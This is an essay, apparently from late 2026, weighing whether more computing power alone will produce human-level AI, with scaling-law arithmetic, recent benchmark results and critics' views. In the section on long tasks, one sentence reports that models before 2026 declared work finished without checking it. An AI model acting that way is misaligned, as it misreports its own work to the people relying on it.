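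Alex Krizhevsky, a student of Hinton's at the University of Toronto, trained AlexNet, a network with 60 million weights, on two Nvidia graphics cards in his bedroom at his parents' house. The network didn't fit in one card's three gigabytes of memory, so he put half of it on each card and had the cards exchange results only at certain layers. Each training run took five or six days. In the contest, every program had five guesses at what a photograph showed. All five of AlexNet's guesses were wrong on 15.3% of the images, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Hardly any leading computer vision papers had used neural networks before then, but almost all did afterwards.

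Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton wrote in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) that all their experiments suggested they could get better results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". Results from later image networks confirmed this prediction, which is close to a small-scale version of the scaling hypothesis.

But AlexNet also differed from earlier networks in its design and training. Its units replaced negative numbers with zero, where most earlier designs had used smooth curves, and in a smaller test this made training six times faster. The team wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks otherwise. They also used dropout, a recent technique that switches off half the units in some layers at random during training. Without it, the network overfitted badly, meaning it learned its training images too closely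 and did worse on new ones. Cropping and mirroring the photographs gave the team 2,048 times as many training images, though these were very similar to one another.

Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland had already trained a network called DanNet on GPUs, and in 2011 it won four image-recognition contests. These contests used smaller datasets, and the wins didn't persuade most researchers to switch to neural networks. GPUs were therefore not enough to produce AlexNet's effect without something like ImageNet. AlexNet's success is strong evidence that a shortage of computing power had held back a good idea for 25 years, but the data and methods had improved too, so it can't show what computing power would have done alone.

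### What ten times more training compute does

AlexNet beat its rivals by a large margin. Language models later let researchers measure the effect of scale much more finely. Developers first train such a model to predict the next token in a text, a stage called pretraining. If the model gives the correct token a probability of p, its error on that token is −ln p, which is zero when p is 1 and rises as p falls. The loss is the average error over many tokens.

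A scaling law is a measured formula that predicts the loss from a model's size, its data and its training compute. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, with between 70 million and over 16 billion weights, and proposed this one:

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

L is the loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even for a perfect predictor, because a writer can continue most sentences in several ways. The second term is the extra error from the model's limited size. A sets how large this error is, and α sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows. The third term is the extra error from limited training data. B sets how large this error is, and β sets how fast it shrinks as the amount of data grows.

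The researchers find the five constants by fitting the formula to their training runs. The original fit was slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the runs from a graph and found that the published constants didn't match them. The original team had rounded its constants too heavily, and its fitting program had stopped too early. With the corrected constants, the formula is

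$$L=1.8172+\frac{482.01}{N^{0.3478}}+\frac{2085.43}{D^{0.3658}}$$

Training compute, C, is about 6 × N × D FLOP, because each weight takes about two operations per token to make the prediction and another four to work out the adjustment. To find the best split of a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more text, we can put D = C/(6N) into the formula and find the lowest loss. The best model size then grows in proportion to C<sup>β/(α+β)</sup>. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that α and β are nearly equal, so the exponent is close to a half. With ten times more compute, the lowest loss therefore comes from multiplying both the weights and the tokens by about √10, or 3.2.

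Hoffmann's team trained a model called Chinchilla with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, using about 5.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. For Chinchilla, the formula gives

$$L=1.8172+0.0815+0.0752=1.9739$$

Ten times more compute pays for about 221 billion weights and 4.4 trillion tokens:

$$L=1.8172+0.0546+0.0493=1.9211$$

Ten times the computing lowers the loss by less than 3%. The probability that the model typically gives to the right token rises from 13.9% to 14.6%, and the limit is 16.2%. The drop in loss is small because most of the loss is irreducible. The part that training can remove falls by a third. Another tenfold increase would remove about a third of what is left and bring the loss to 1.886. In this formula, the loss keeps falling as computing grows, but each further cut of about a third takes ten times as much computing as the last.

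*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested formulas of this kind by fitting them to smaller training runs and predicting larger ones. The Hoffmann formula fitted the smaller runs well, but its predictions got worse as the gap in compute between the smaller and larger runs widened.

The worked example also assumes that developers can find three times as much text. If they can't, and they put all the extra compute into a model with 700 billion weights, the loss falls only to 1.929. Even an infinitely large model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens would have a loss of 1.892, which a balanced model could reach with about 60 times Chinchilla's compute. By Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates, a model with a trillion weights needs 21 trillion tokens and 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, somewhat less than the largest training runs of 2026, and a model with ten trillion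 weights needs 216 trillion tokens. So the evidence scientists cite most often for scaling implies that chips alone are not enough, because the need for data grows with the compute.

Chinchilla shows how much a better method can improve results. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher used about the same training compute, but it was four times larger and was trained on less than a quarter as much text. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 academic and professional subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% of the questions correctly and Gopher 60.0%. The corrected formula implies that a balanced model could have matched Gopher's loss with about half its compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers now often train small models on far more text than Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per weight recommends, because small models are cheaper to run.

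### From lower loss to new abilities

Supporters of scaling hope that a language model with a lower loss will also reason, write programs or do research better, but the formula predicts only the loss.

Branwen explained why the connection should exist by describing what a model learns as it improves. He measured error in bits per character. A model that picks among 256 symbols at random scores 8. Learning how common each letter is lowers the error to about 5 bits, and learning words lowers it to between 3 and 4. At around 2 bits, the model's sentences start to make sense. People score about 0.7. To match them, a model has to get the rare, difficult predictions right, such as how an argument ends or what a character will do after learning that someone lied to her. Branwen concluded that a model that predicted text as well as a person would have to understand as much as a person.

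The most important improvements barely lower a model's average loss. Branwen estimates that always choosing the right pronoun for a named person, rather than guessing between "he" and "she", would lower the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. Later errors, such as describing a character as alive ten sentences after their death, affect it far less. A given fall in loss could therefore come from better reasoning or from knowing slightly more trivia on every subject.

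New abilities can also appear abruptly while the loss falls smoothly. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. Branwen suggested that abrupt gains can also occur when a network changes how it solves a problem. Memorising thousands of sums may at first be easier than learning to add. As the number of examples grows, memorising takes up more of the network, until a general method of addition becomes the simpler solution.

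GPT-3 was Branwen's main evidence that such things happen. It was 117 times larger than its predecessor, GPT-2, but had a very similar design. OpenAI had trained it only to predict text, yet it could pick up a new task from a few examples in the user's request, which GPT-2 could hardly do. As far as Branwen knew, nobody had predicted the size at which this ability would appear.

He also admitted that his argument about perfect prediction had never convinced him on its own. It describes what a model would need to reach human performance, but doesn't show that training will get it there. Learning to reason might take more text than exists, or a network might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. He worried less about these possibilities after GPT-3. That was reasonable, although one surprising success gives little idea of how far the pattern will continue. In *Scaling Hypothesis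 Revisited* (2022), he judged that the hypothesis had held up.

### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

Until 2024, arguments about scaling language models were mostly about pretraining. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought (intermediate text produced before the answer). In the basic version of this method, the model attempts many problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and a program checks the answers. Training then adjusts the weights to make the kind of text that led to correct answers more likely.

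OpenAI found that o1's results improved with more reinforcement learning, and also with more time to work on each answer. Developers thus gained two further uses for computing power. Some of it goes into practice after pretraining, and some into inference, where a model can write a longer chain of thought or make several attempts and keep the best. (Attempts can run side by side, but the steps of a single chain can't, which limits how much parallel chips help.)

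This broadened the view but did not refute it. Practice and search are the two methods Sutton had singled out in 2019, and Go-playing programs had long combined them. In 2020 Branwen had imagined a network 100 times larger than GPT-3, trained on text, images and robotics data, as the core of a system that would learn and plan across thousands of tasks such as coding. In a note added in October 2025, he wrote that this was roughly what had happened.

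Reinforcement learning also makes more training data available, because a model can learn from its own attempts. It works best where a program can easily check the result, as in mathematics and much of programming. Legal arguments and research questions are harder to grade. The Hoffmann formula predicts only how well a model predicts text, so success in pretraining can't show how much practice or longer answers will improve a model, and developers have to measure that separately.

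### What the largest systems do in December 2026

The leading AI systems now carry out long professional tasks, such as writing and repairing large programs, analysing scientific data, drafting legal documents and building financial spreadsheets. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* (2026) compares recent models from three companies on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are versions of the same underlying model, and of the two, only Mythos has a score on the science test.

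| Benchmark | Work tested | Anthropic's Fable or Mythos 5.2 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Google's Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE v2 | Programming | 69.9% | 65.5% | 61.2% |
| AutomationBench | Business workflows | 51.4% | 41.4% | 53.9% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Scientific research | 74.6% | 68.1% | 64.8% |
| RoboDojo | Controlling a simulated two-armed robot | 64.9% | 29.8% | not listed |

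OpenAI has since improved on some of these results. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored nine points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science, and higher than Mythos 5.2. On legal assignments that involve finding the relevant facts across many documents and meeting every requirement of a brief, GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as Fable 5.2.

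Some results go beyond office work. An Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 copies of itself, which wrote, tested and reviewed code around the clock for eight days. The system starts up on a laptop and has its own core, drivers for the disk, keyboard and network, and an installer. Mythos 5.2 found a new way to predict the structure of capsids, the protein shells that carry some gene therapies into cells, and accurately modelled 28 of the 34 it attempted. Fable 5.2 also controls robots on tasks Anthropic never explicitly trained it to do. On RoboDojo, it beat most systems built specially for robots, as one would expect from Sutton's lesson.

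At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may one day look back on the model as the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term close in meaning to human-level AI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (2026) reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments where players must work out what to do. It needed about half as many actions per level as people did. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, called this a meaningful step change but said that solving such puzzles does not prove that a model is AGI, because they are much more closed and predictable than the real world.

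The best model in the table failed nearly half of the business workflows in AutomationBench. Skilled people would presumably fail some of them too, so this doesn't settle how the model compares with a person, but a system that could do nearly all intellectual work reliably would probably not fail so often. Judging by these results, AI surpasses people at a growing number of demanding tasks but is still uneven across the rest.

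### Scaling helped, but did it do this alone?

More computing power clearly contributed to these abilities. AlexNet needed GPUs, and GPT-3 gained skills that GPT-2 lacked, with few changes except more weights, data and compute. Nobody has built a comparable system using 1990s computers.

Recent models differ from GPT-3 in many ways besides size, which makes it harder to credit scale alone. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with a special harness, the software that connects a model to its task, but 62.7% with the benchmark's standard harness. The harness accounts for the 37-point difference, since the model was the same size. GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work with many steps, at less than a third of the cost. Some of the saving came from lower prices, since OpenAI cut its token prices by 20%, and by 60% for cached input, which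 is text the model has already processed. But even a 60% cut on everything would have left the cost at 40% of the old one, so something else, such as shorter outputs, must also have reduced it. Extra training compute may have helped to make the newer model more efficient, but more computing per task is unlikely to explain its higher score.

Supporters of the scaling view can reply that most of these improvements are still general methods for turning computation into ability. Developers trained large networks on broad data, let them practise, and gave them more time to work, rather than writing out the rules of grammar, contract law and robot control by hand. This is a fair defence of Sutton, whose argument was about which kinds of method work best and left room for new ones. It gives less support to the claim that existing methods need only more computing power, since developers kept changing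 the methods as they scaled them up. A clean test would train a model by GPT-3's recipe with the data and compute of 2026, but companies have little reason to pay for one when better recipes are available.

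## The view that new ideas are missing, and what expert surveys show

Some researchers think the most important changes in AI's methods are still to come. They argue that today's AI lacks abilities that people have, that nobody yet knows how to build these abilities, and that running current methods on faster hardware won't produce them. This argument is older than language models, and its proponents have named different missing abilities over the years, so some of their claims can be compared with what AI can do in December 2026.

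### Brittle software and the complexity brake

In September 2000, Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for early work on virtual reality, argued against Kurzweil, Moravec and others who expected faster hardware to produce AI. *One Half a Manifesto*, his essay for Edge, described a kind of reverse Moore's law, in which software became slower and more bloated as processors got faster and memory got cheaper, until it had used up the gains. He admitted that this was a little unfair, since speech recognition and translation had improved, but he thought the basic techniques for writing software had not kept up with hardware. He saw no evidence that Moore's law was steep enough to overcome these problems without "additional unforeseen intellectual achievements".

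Lanier returned to the subject in a 2006 essay in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, calling software brittle because it "breaks before it bends". One wrong character can stop a hand-written program completely, whereas Lanier believed that a small change in an animal's genes usually makes a small change in its body. The programmer Eric Raymond disputed the biology in Cato Unbound's *Reply to Lanier* (2006), pointing out that a single mutation in the genes that lay out a fruit fly's body can have drastic effects.

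Neural networks answer Lanier's point about brittle software better than fruit flies do. Backpropagation works only because a slight change in a weight changes the output slightly, so the learned part of an AI system can tolerate small changes. Developers avoided much of the brittleness by having machines learn what programmers used to write by hand. Lanier was therefore right that new ideas would be needed as well as hardware, but software has changed since he made his argument.

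Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made the best-known version of this argument in 2011. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they reasoned that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that this software could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from a way of duplicating brains, or from building something equivalent from scratch. They did not expect any of these to succeed by 2045. One reason was what they called the complexity brake. In a passage quoted in Kling's *The Complexity Brake*, they explain that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Evolution shaped each structure in the brain for a particular job, whereas a computer has billions of identical transistors.

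Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that people can scan and simulate a system they don't understand. That route has not yet produced a lifelike worm or a thinking mouse, so the brake may still apply to it. But Cannon's general point, that understanding doesn't have to come first, holds for the third route. Developers train language models without a theory of how the finished network works, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in September 2026 that understanding exactly what models can do gets harder as they improve. Allen and Greaves could still be right about 2045, but for a different reason.

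In 2008, the psychologist Steven Pinker made the simpler objection that processing power alone doesn't solve problems. Hardly anyone disputes this, as the first section explained. Later critics are more specific about what is missing.

### Sutskever on generalisation

Several of them helped to build the methods that scaled. Ilya Sutskever co-created AlexNet, co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI). In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*) that AI had gone through an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. Companies liked scaling, he said, because more data and computing power reliably gave a better model, which made it a low-risk investment. But the text for pretraining is finite, and computers are now so large that he doubted another hundredfold increase would transform AI. He concluded that the field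 was "back to the age of research again, just with big computers".

Sutskever believes the missing ability is reliable generalisation, which means applying what one has learned to new situations. He described a model that does very well on hard programming tests but, when a user asks it to fix a bug, introduces a second one. When the user points out the second bug, the model brings back the first. He compared such a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. He thought another student who practises for 100 hours and also does well would probably have the better career. He suspected that companies choose exercises for reinforcement learning with the benchmarks in mind, which would make models do better on tests than in everyday use.

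One objection is that people learn quickly because evolution gave them a head start. Sutskever accepts this for seeing and moving. He thinks that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them specifically, and people still learn them from far fewer examples than a model needs. He infers that people have a better learning method than models do. This is plausible but not conclusive, because mathematics may draw on older abilities, such as reasoning about space.

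Some new ideas only save computing power, so more hardware can substitute for them. Sutskever gives the example of value functions. In basic reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before a program grades its answer, and it learns nothing until then. A value function estimates along the way how well the model is doing, much as a chess player who loses a piece can tell before the game ends that something went wrong. Sutskever expects value functions to make training more efficient, but he thinks anything they make possible could also be done without them, only more slowly. He considers poor generalisation a more fundamental problem.

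Sutskever does think computing power matters. He told Patel that researchers in the 1990s had good ideas but could only demonstrate them on a very small scale, which convinced nobody. He thinks researchers can now demonstrate a new idea with much less computing power than the largest computers provide. AlexNet used two GPUs, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs from 2017, which he said were equivalent to about two of today's. Patel objected that the transformer became standard only after it had worked at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. He also accepted that building the best possible system takes far more computing power than testing an idea. In July 2026 his company, SSI, announced a partnership in which Nvidia invested $5 billion and promised SSI access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin computers, according to Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI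 y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA*.

Sutskever mentioned that matching human learning may be harder than he expects if neurons do more computing than most people think and this matters for learning. That would make hardware more important again. The low and high estimates of the brain's computing power differ because of the same uncertainty about how much computing neurons do.

His claim about scale is testable, but not yet. If the largest training runs keep growing 3.6-fold a year, a hundredfold increase takes

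$$\frac{\ln 100}{\ln 3.6}\approx 3.6\ \text{years}$$

which means waiting until the middle of 2029. If models trained by today's methods could then pick up an unfamiliar profession about as fast as a person, Sutskever would be wrong. He expects these methods to keep improving for a while and then "peter out". He also expects a system that learns as well as a person within 5 to 20 years of the interview, or between 2030 and 2045. So even a prominent critic of scaling thinks human-level AI could be close.

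### Sutton on learning after release

Supporters of scaling often cite Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson*, but Sutton has become one of the best-known doubters of language models. His September 2025 interview with Patel opened with the question of whether language models are a dead end. He has since co-founded the company Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview, his main complaint is that a language model's weights never change after its release. He finds it strange to credit a system with PhD-level expertise when it no longer learns from what happens to it.

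Sutton sees language models as an example both for and against his lesson. They support it because they turned enormous amounts of computing into ability. But they did so by learning from what people had written, and because the internet is finite, he thinks this reliance on human knowledge may eventually limit them. He calls their command of language an amazing scientific breakthrough that nobody had anticipated, but estimates that the fluent use of language is only "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". He did not explain how he reached that figure.

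This rests on what Sutton and Javed call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complicated than any mind in it, if only because it contains other minds of similar complexity. Every mind must therefore rely on rough approximations and keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in. Sutton rejects synthetic data (training material that developers generate with programs) as a way around the shortage of text for the same reason. Javed gave the example of a drone that navigates by echoes, like a bat. To train it on synthetic data, experts would first have to work out what the right data looks like, but a drone that could learn from its own flights wouldn't need the experts. The interviewer, Sonya Huang, objected that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation and do well. Javed answered that engineers had to keep finding and correcting the simulator's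 mistakes, and he wants the machine to do that itself.

Developers could simply keep training a model after release, but this causes a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. In ordinary training, each weight $w_i$ changes by a rule of roughly this form:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - s_i\,g_i$$

Here $g_i$ measures how steeply the error rises as the weight increases, and the step size $s_i$ sets how far the weight moves. Updating a whole network on a single new example damages much of what it had already learned. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, avoids this by updating its autocomplete model on large batches of data from many users. Javed accepts that this is continual learning, but an inefficient kind, because one user can't teach a personal copy of the model something specific.

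Sutton and Javed propose a two-part remedy. The network would learn a separate step size for every weight, so that most weights hardly move and new examples don't overwrite them. Training would also keep adding new units with random weights and use backpropagation to test which are useful. An ordinary network has random weights only at the start, and training gradually uses up the variety they provide. Sutton's group published an algorithm of this second kind, called continual backpropagation, in *Nature*. Javed thinks developers would have to train new models from scratch to benefit, because the network has to learn its step sizes along with everything else. Neither pointed to a large model that already works this way.

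They think the missing piece is an algorithm, but their timetable also depends on better hardware. They want to run a model with a trillion weights on 20 watts, about what a brain uses. Javed called this impossible with current memory chips. Sutton expects computing efficiency to double every 18 months, or grow about 100-fold in ten years, so a system that needs 2,000 watts today would need 20 by then.

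Patel replied in a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast that fossil fuels are not renewable, but using them did not lead civilisation to a dead end. He argued that imitating human text could similarly give models enough ability to start learning from their own experience. He expects language models to reach AGI first and then build successors based on Sutton's vision. If he is right, Sutton has correctly identified a missing ability but is wrong that people must supply it before AI can reach human level. More direct evidence against Sutton would be a language model with fixed weights that got steadily better at a particular job over several months, as a new employee does.

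### World models and written rules

Yann LeCun, who trained some of the first convolutional networks, thinks AI mainly lacks an understanding of the physical world. He left Meta after 12 years and started a company, AMI, with a reported $1 billion. In July 2026 he told an audience in Paris that language models are useful but won't lead to real intelligence, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*.

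LeCun often compares the data that a language model and a small child take in. The figures appear in Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người*. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in its first four years, and its eyes send the brain about two megabytes a second:

$$16{,}000\ \text{h}\times 3{,}600\ \text{s/h}\times 2\ \text{MB/s}\approx 115\ \text{terabytes}$$

A large language model might train on 20 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, or 60 terabytes. Measured in bytes, a four-year-old has received more data than the model.

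This comparison is weaker evidence against scaling than it looks. Much of what a child sees changes little from one moment to the next, so the byte count overstates how much there is to learn from. Sutskever made the same point when he said that five-year-olds spend most of their time at home and see little variety. If the only problem were the kind of data, developers could solve it by using more computing power to train on video.

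LeCun's argument therefore also depends on a claim about method. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* explains his alternative, called JEPA. A language model predicts the next word, and a similar system for video would predict every pixel. JEPA first compresses its input into an abstract summary, then predicts the summary of what comes next, so it can ignore details such as the exact movement of leaves. An AI system could use the resulting world model to simulate an action before taking it. A robot running Meta's V-JEPA 2 learned to move unfamiliar objects on command. But so far, this kind of planning works only for fairly short and specific tasks. LeCun's claim would be wrong if a scaled-up language model learned to handle unfamiliar objects in real homes as well as a person does.

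Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, thinks neural networks cannot reason reliably and need to be combined with symbolic AI, in which programmers write the rules. He has argued for more than 20 years that networks alone are not enough, and he called for such hybrids in 2022. In November 2026 he claimed that AI companies had quietly been building them since late 2023. According to Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026), he accused the companies of letting the public believe they were only making models bigger, because a simple story makes it easier to raise money.

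His best evidence is the size of the harness that companies build around a model. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the more than 500,000 lines of code in the harness for Claude Code, its programming assistant. Researchers at two universities estimated that 98.4% of this code was infrastructure around a simple loop, in which the model outputs a request and the program carries it out. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes nearly the opposite view. In February 2026 he restated his 2017 hypothesis that clever new methods matter little compared with computing power, data and length of training.

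The number of lines is a poor measure of what the rules contribute. Expert systems, the symbolic programs of the 1980s, contained a specialist's knowledge of a subject. A modern harness manages permissions, tools and memory, while the model supplies the knowledge of the subject. Still, the harness can make a large difference. It added 37 points to GPT-6 Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles. Marcus has good evidence that companies no longer rely on bigger models alone, but less for his older claim that networks need hand-written rules to reason. If a model did equally well with a minimal harness, that would be evidence against both claims.

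Rules can sometimes replace a great deal of computing. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a program without a neural network for ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of reasoning puzzles. It searches for short programs that reproduce the examples in each puzzle. It solved 13.33% of the public set, and each puzzle took 30 seconds of an ordinary processor's time and cost $0.000035. Together with a neural network, it scored 31.53% in a public contest. The experiment shows that the computing power a task requires depends heavily on the program, but the scores are too low to show that human-level AI needs symbolic methods.

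### Which gaps have narrowed

AI's ability to invent has changed most clearly. In 2025, while still at Meta, LeCun described a language model as a system with a gigantic memory that retrieves answers and doesn't invent new solutions, according to Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun*. By September 2026 OpenAI's models were solving mathematical problems that had been open for a century, as its president, Greg Brockman, pointed out in Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*. Those solutions did not exist to be retrieved, so LeCun was wrong about this. But programs can check many answers in mathematics, which makes it well suited to reinforcement learning, so success there is weaker evidence of invention in fields without clear right answers.

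Models have also become much better at long tasks. The columnist who reported Marcus's claims for Infobae builds AI systems for companies. He writes that until 2025, a model left alone for ten steps lost track of the task, declared work finished without checking it, and forgot the middle of long jobs. In 2026, Fable 5.2 kept its operating-system project going for eight days. The columnist partly credits rules outside the model. Better models must have contributed too, since such rules can't supply skill that a model lacks. The gap has not closed, because models still fail at many business workflows.

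Generalisation is harder to judge. The unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3 test something close to the ability Sutskever said was missing, so GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score seriously challenges the claim that models generalise far worse than people. But much of that score depended on the special harness, and Sutskever would probably suspect that training had prepared the model for this kind of test. A fairer comparison would use tasks that developers couldn't anticipate and measure how quickly people and models improve at them.

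Fable 5.2's results with a simulated robot weaken LeCun's argument that language models are the wrong starting point, although a simulation leaves out much of what makes real objects hard to handle.

AI systems remain far behind people in sample efficiency, the ability to learn from few examples. A writer for Transformer had to practise driving for 50 hours before qualifying for a licence in Florida, which is 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's driverless cars have covered more than 200 million miles on real roads, over 100,000 times as far, and billions more in simulation. This comparison ignores the 16 years a teenager has spent seeing and moving before learning to drive. It also measures only the speed of learning, and a system that learns slowly can still end up driving very well. Companies can often provide the extra practice, since one system's training serves every car in the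 fleet. Slow learning matters more in jobs where examples are rare.

Learning on the job has changed least. A model can use information from the current conversation, and a harness can save notes for later ones, but the weights usually don't change. Cursor's batch updates are a partial exception. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported rumours in August 2026 that SSI had a model whose weights change while it reads a document. Sutskever had not commented, and the article relied on an investor, unnamed experts and a post on X, so it is weak evidence that anyone has solved the problem.

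Because computing power and methods improved together in all these areas, each side can cite the results as evidence. Marcus says companies progressed by adding the rules he had recommended, while supporters of scaling can say that larger models made those rules useful. Even Sutskever finds the boundary unclear, and asked Patel whether a more productive way to use the same computers would count as scaling or just a better use of resources. A fair test would have to specify in advance which changes count as new ideas.

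Investors have backed the missing-ideas view as well as the scaling view. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites The Economist's count of 29 new research laboratories that raised $23 billion in two years. Fewer than 35% had released a commercial product. Not all of them reject scaling, but their funding shows that a pitch based on new ideas can also raise money, so Marcus's point about financial motives applies to both sides.

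### What the surveys asked

Individual critics may be unrepresentative, so surveys are useful. In March 2025 a scientific society for AI researchers, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), released a report about where their field is heading. The society's outgoing president, Francesca Rossi, led the work, which covered 17 topics, according to AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025). In the report's survey, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

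*Teun van der Weij's Shortform* notes that 67% of the survey's 475 respondents worked in universities and 19% in companies. If they were a random sample of AI researchers, the 76% would be accurate to within about four percentage points. But people who choose to answer a survey may differ from those who don't. The balance between universities and companies also matters, because academics rarely get to work with the largest training runs and might underrate them, while company researchers have a financial interest in scaling.

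The question was about sufficiency, and it covered all current approaches, not only language models. Someone could answer "very unlikely" and still think that human-level AI requires much more hardware, or that the missing ideas will arrive next year. The wording also leaves open what counts as a current approach. OpenAI had released o1 six months earlier, so some respondents may have included reinforcement learning on long chains of thought, while others may have thought only of larger pretrained models. The Decoder reports that 60% of respondents expected humanlike reasoning to require at least half of the methods to be symbolic. This result depends on how methods are counted. Claude Code could already qualify if the measure is lines of code, though few respondents are likely to have meant that.

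In an earlier survey, conducted in 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked researchers which approaches might contribute most to machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The 170 respondents could choose several from a list. About 37% chose faster computing hardware, 48% cognitive science and 40% artificial neural networks. About a third chose methods that were still completely unknown. Because the question was about contribution, the answers don't show whether respondents thought faster hardware would be enough, or whether they thought it was necessary.

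In a 2016 survey, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, asked machine-learning researchers about past progress instead. It told them that the price of computing had fallen by a factor of 20 in ten years, and asked how much less progress in AI they would have expected if the price had fallen by a factor of only five. This is a better way to find out how much researchers think hardware has mattered. But a researcher who believed that half the progress would not have happened could still think the other half depended on new ideas, or that the last step to human-level AI will need something different altogether.

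The AAAI result is good evidence that AI researchers in early 2025 did not generally agree that scaling would be enough. It is much weaker evidence that scaling will fail, because experts at building AI are not necessarily good at forecasting it. For example, Müller and Bostrom ran their survey around the time AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, yet more respondents chose cognitive science than neural networks.

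Such answers can also go out of date quickly. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, researchers collectively gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In a larger survey of 2,778 researchers a year later, the date was 2047. The time remaining until that date had fallen from 38 years to 24, and millions of people had started using ChatGPT between the two surveys. The AAAI survey is at least 21 months old, and none of the 2026 models existed when people answered it. If the computing power used in the largest training runs kept growing 3.6-fold a year, it is now about nine times what it was then.

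Individual statements are less systematic evidence than surveys of how opinion changed during 2026. LeCun, Marcus and Sutton all repeated their objections that year. Brockman said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, told WIRED that the consensus was that the next year or two would be "crunch time for humanity" (quoted by Singh). Coxon's account of other people's beliefs can't replace a survey of them, and people inside the leading companies may be more impressed by AI than researchers elsewhere. Any new survey would also need to define its terms carefully. A few days before Brockman's announcement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI a very poorly defined term "at best".

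## Whether parallel computing power will keep growing

The hundredfold increase in computing power that Sutskever discussed will happen only if recent growth lasts long enough. *Trends in AI*, which the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, gives a growth rate of five times a year since 2020 for the training compute of the largest language models. Epoch AI also found growth of 4.4 times a year across AI models since 2010. The review of Cotra's forecast used 3.6 times a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes 3.6 years, compared with 2.9 years at five times a year.

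The computing power used in the largest training runs is growing by twice as large a factor each year as the supply of new AI chips. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024, down from about six in 2023. A dollar spent on chips has bought 49% more computing power each year since 2023, so spending must have grown by a factor of about 2.5 / 1.49, or 1.7, a year. Training runs can keep growing faster than the chip supply for a while, because even the largest data centre holds only a small part of the world's AI chips, but not indefinitely.

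### What makes up the fivefold growth

A developer can increase training compute by running more chips, running them for longer, or buying faster ones. Epoch AI finds that the training time of leading language models has grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020. The speed of individual chips has grown about 1.6 times a year since 2015, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. If these factors account for all the growth, the yearly increase in the number of chips must be about

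$$\frac{5}{1.4\times 1.6}\approx 2.2$$

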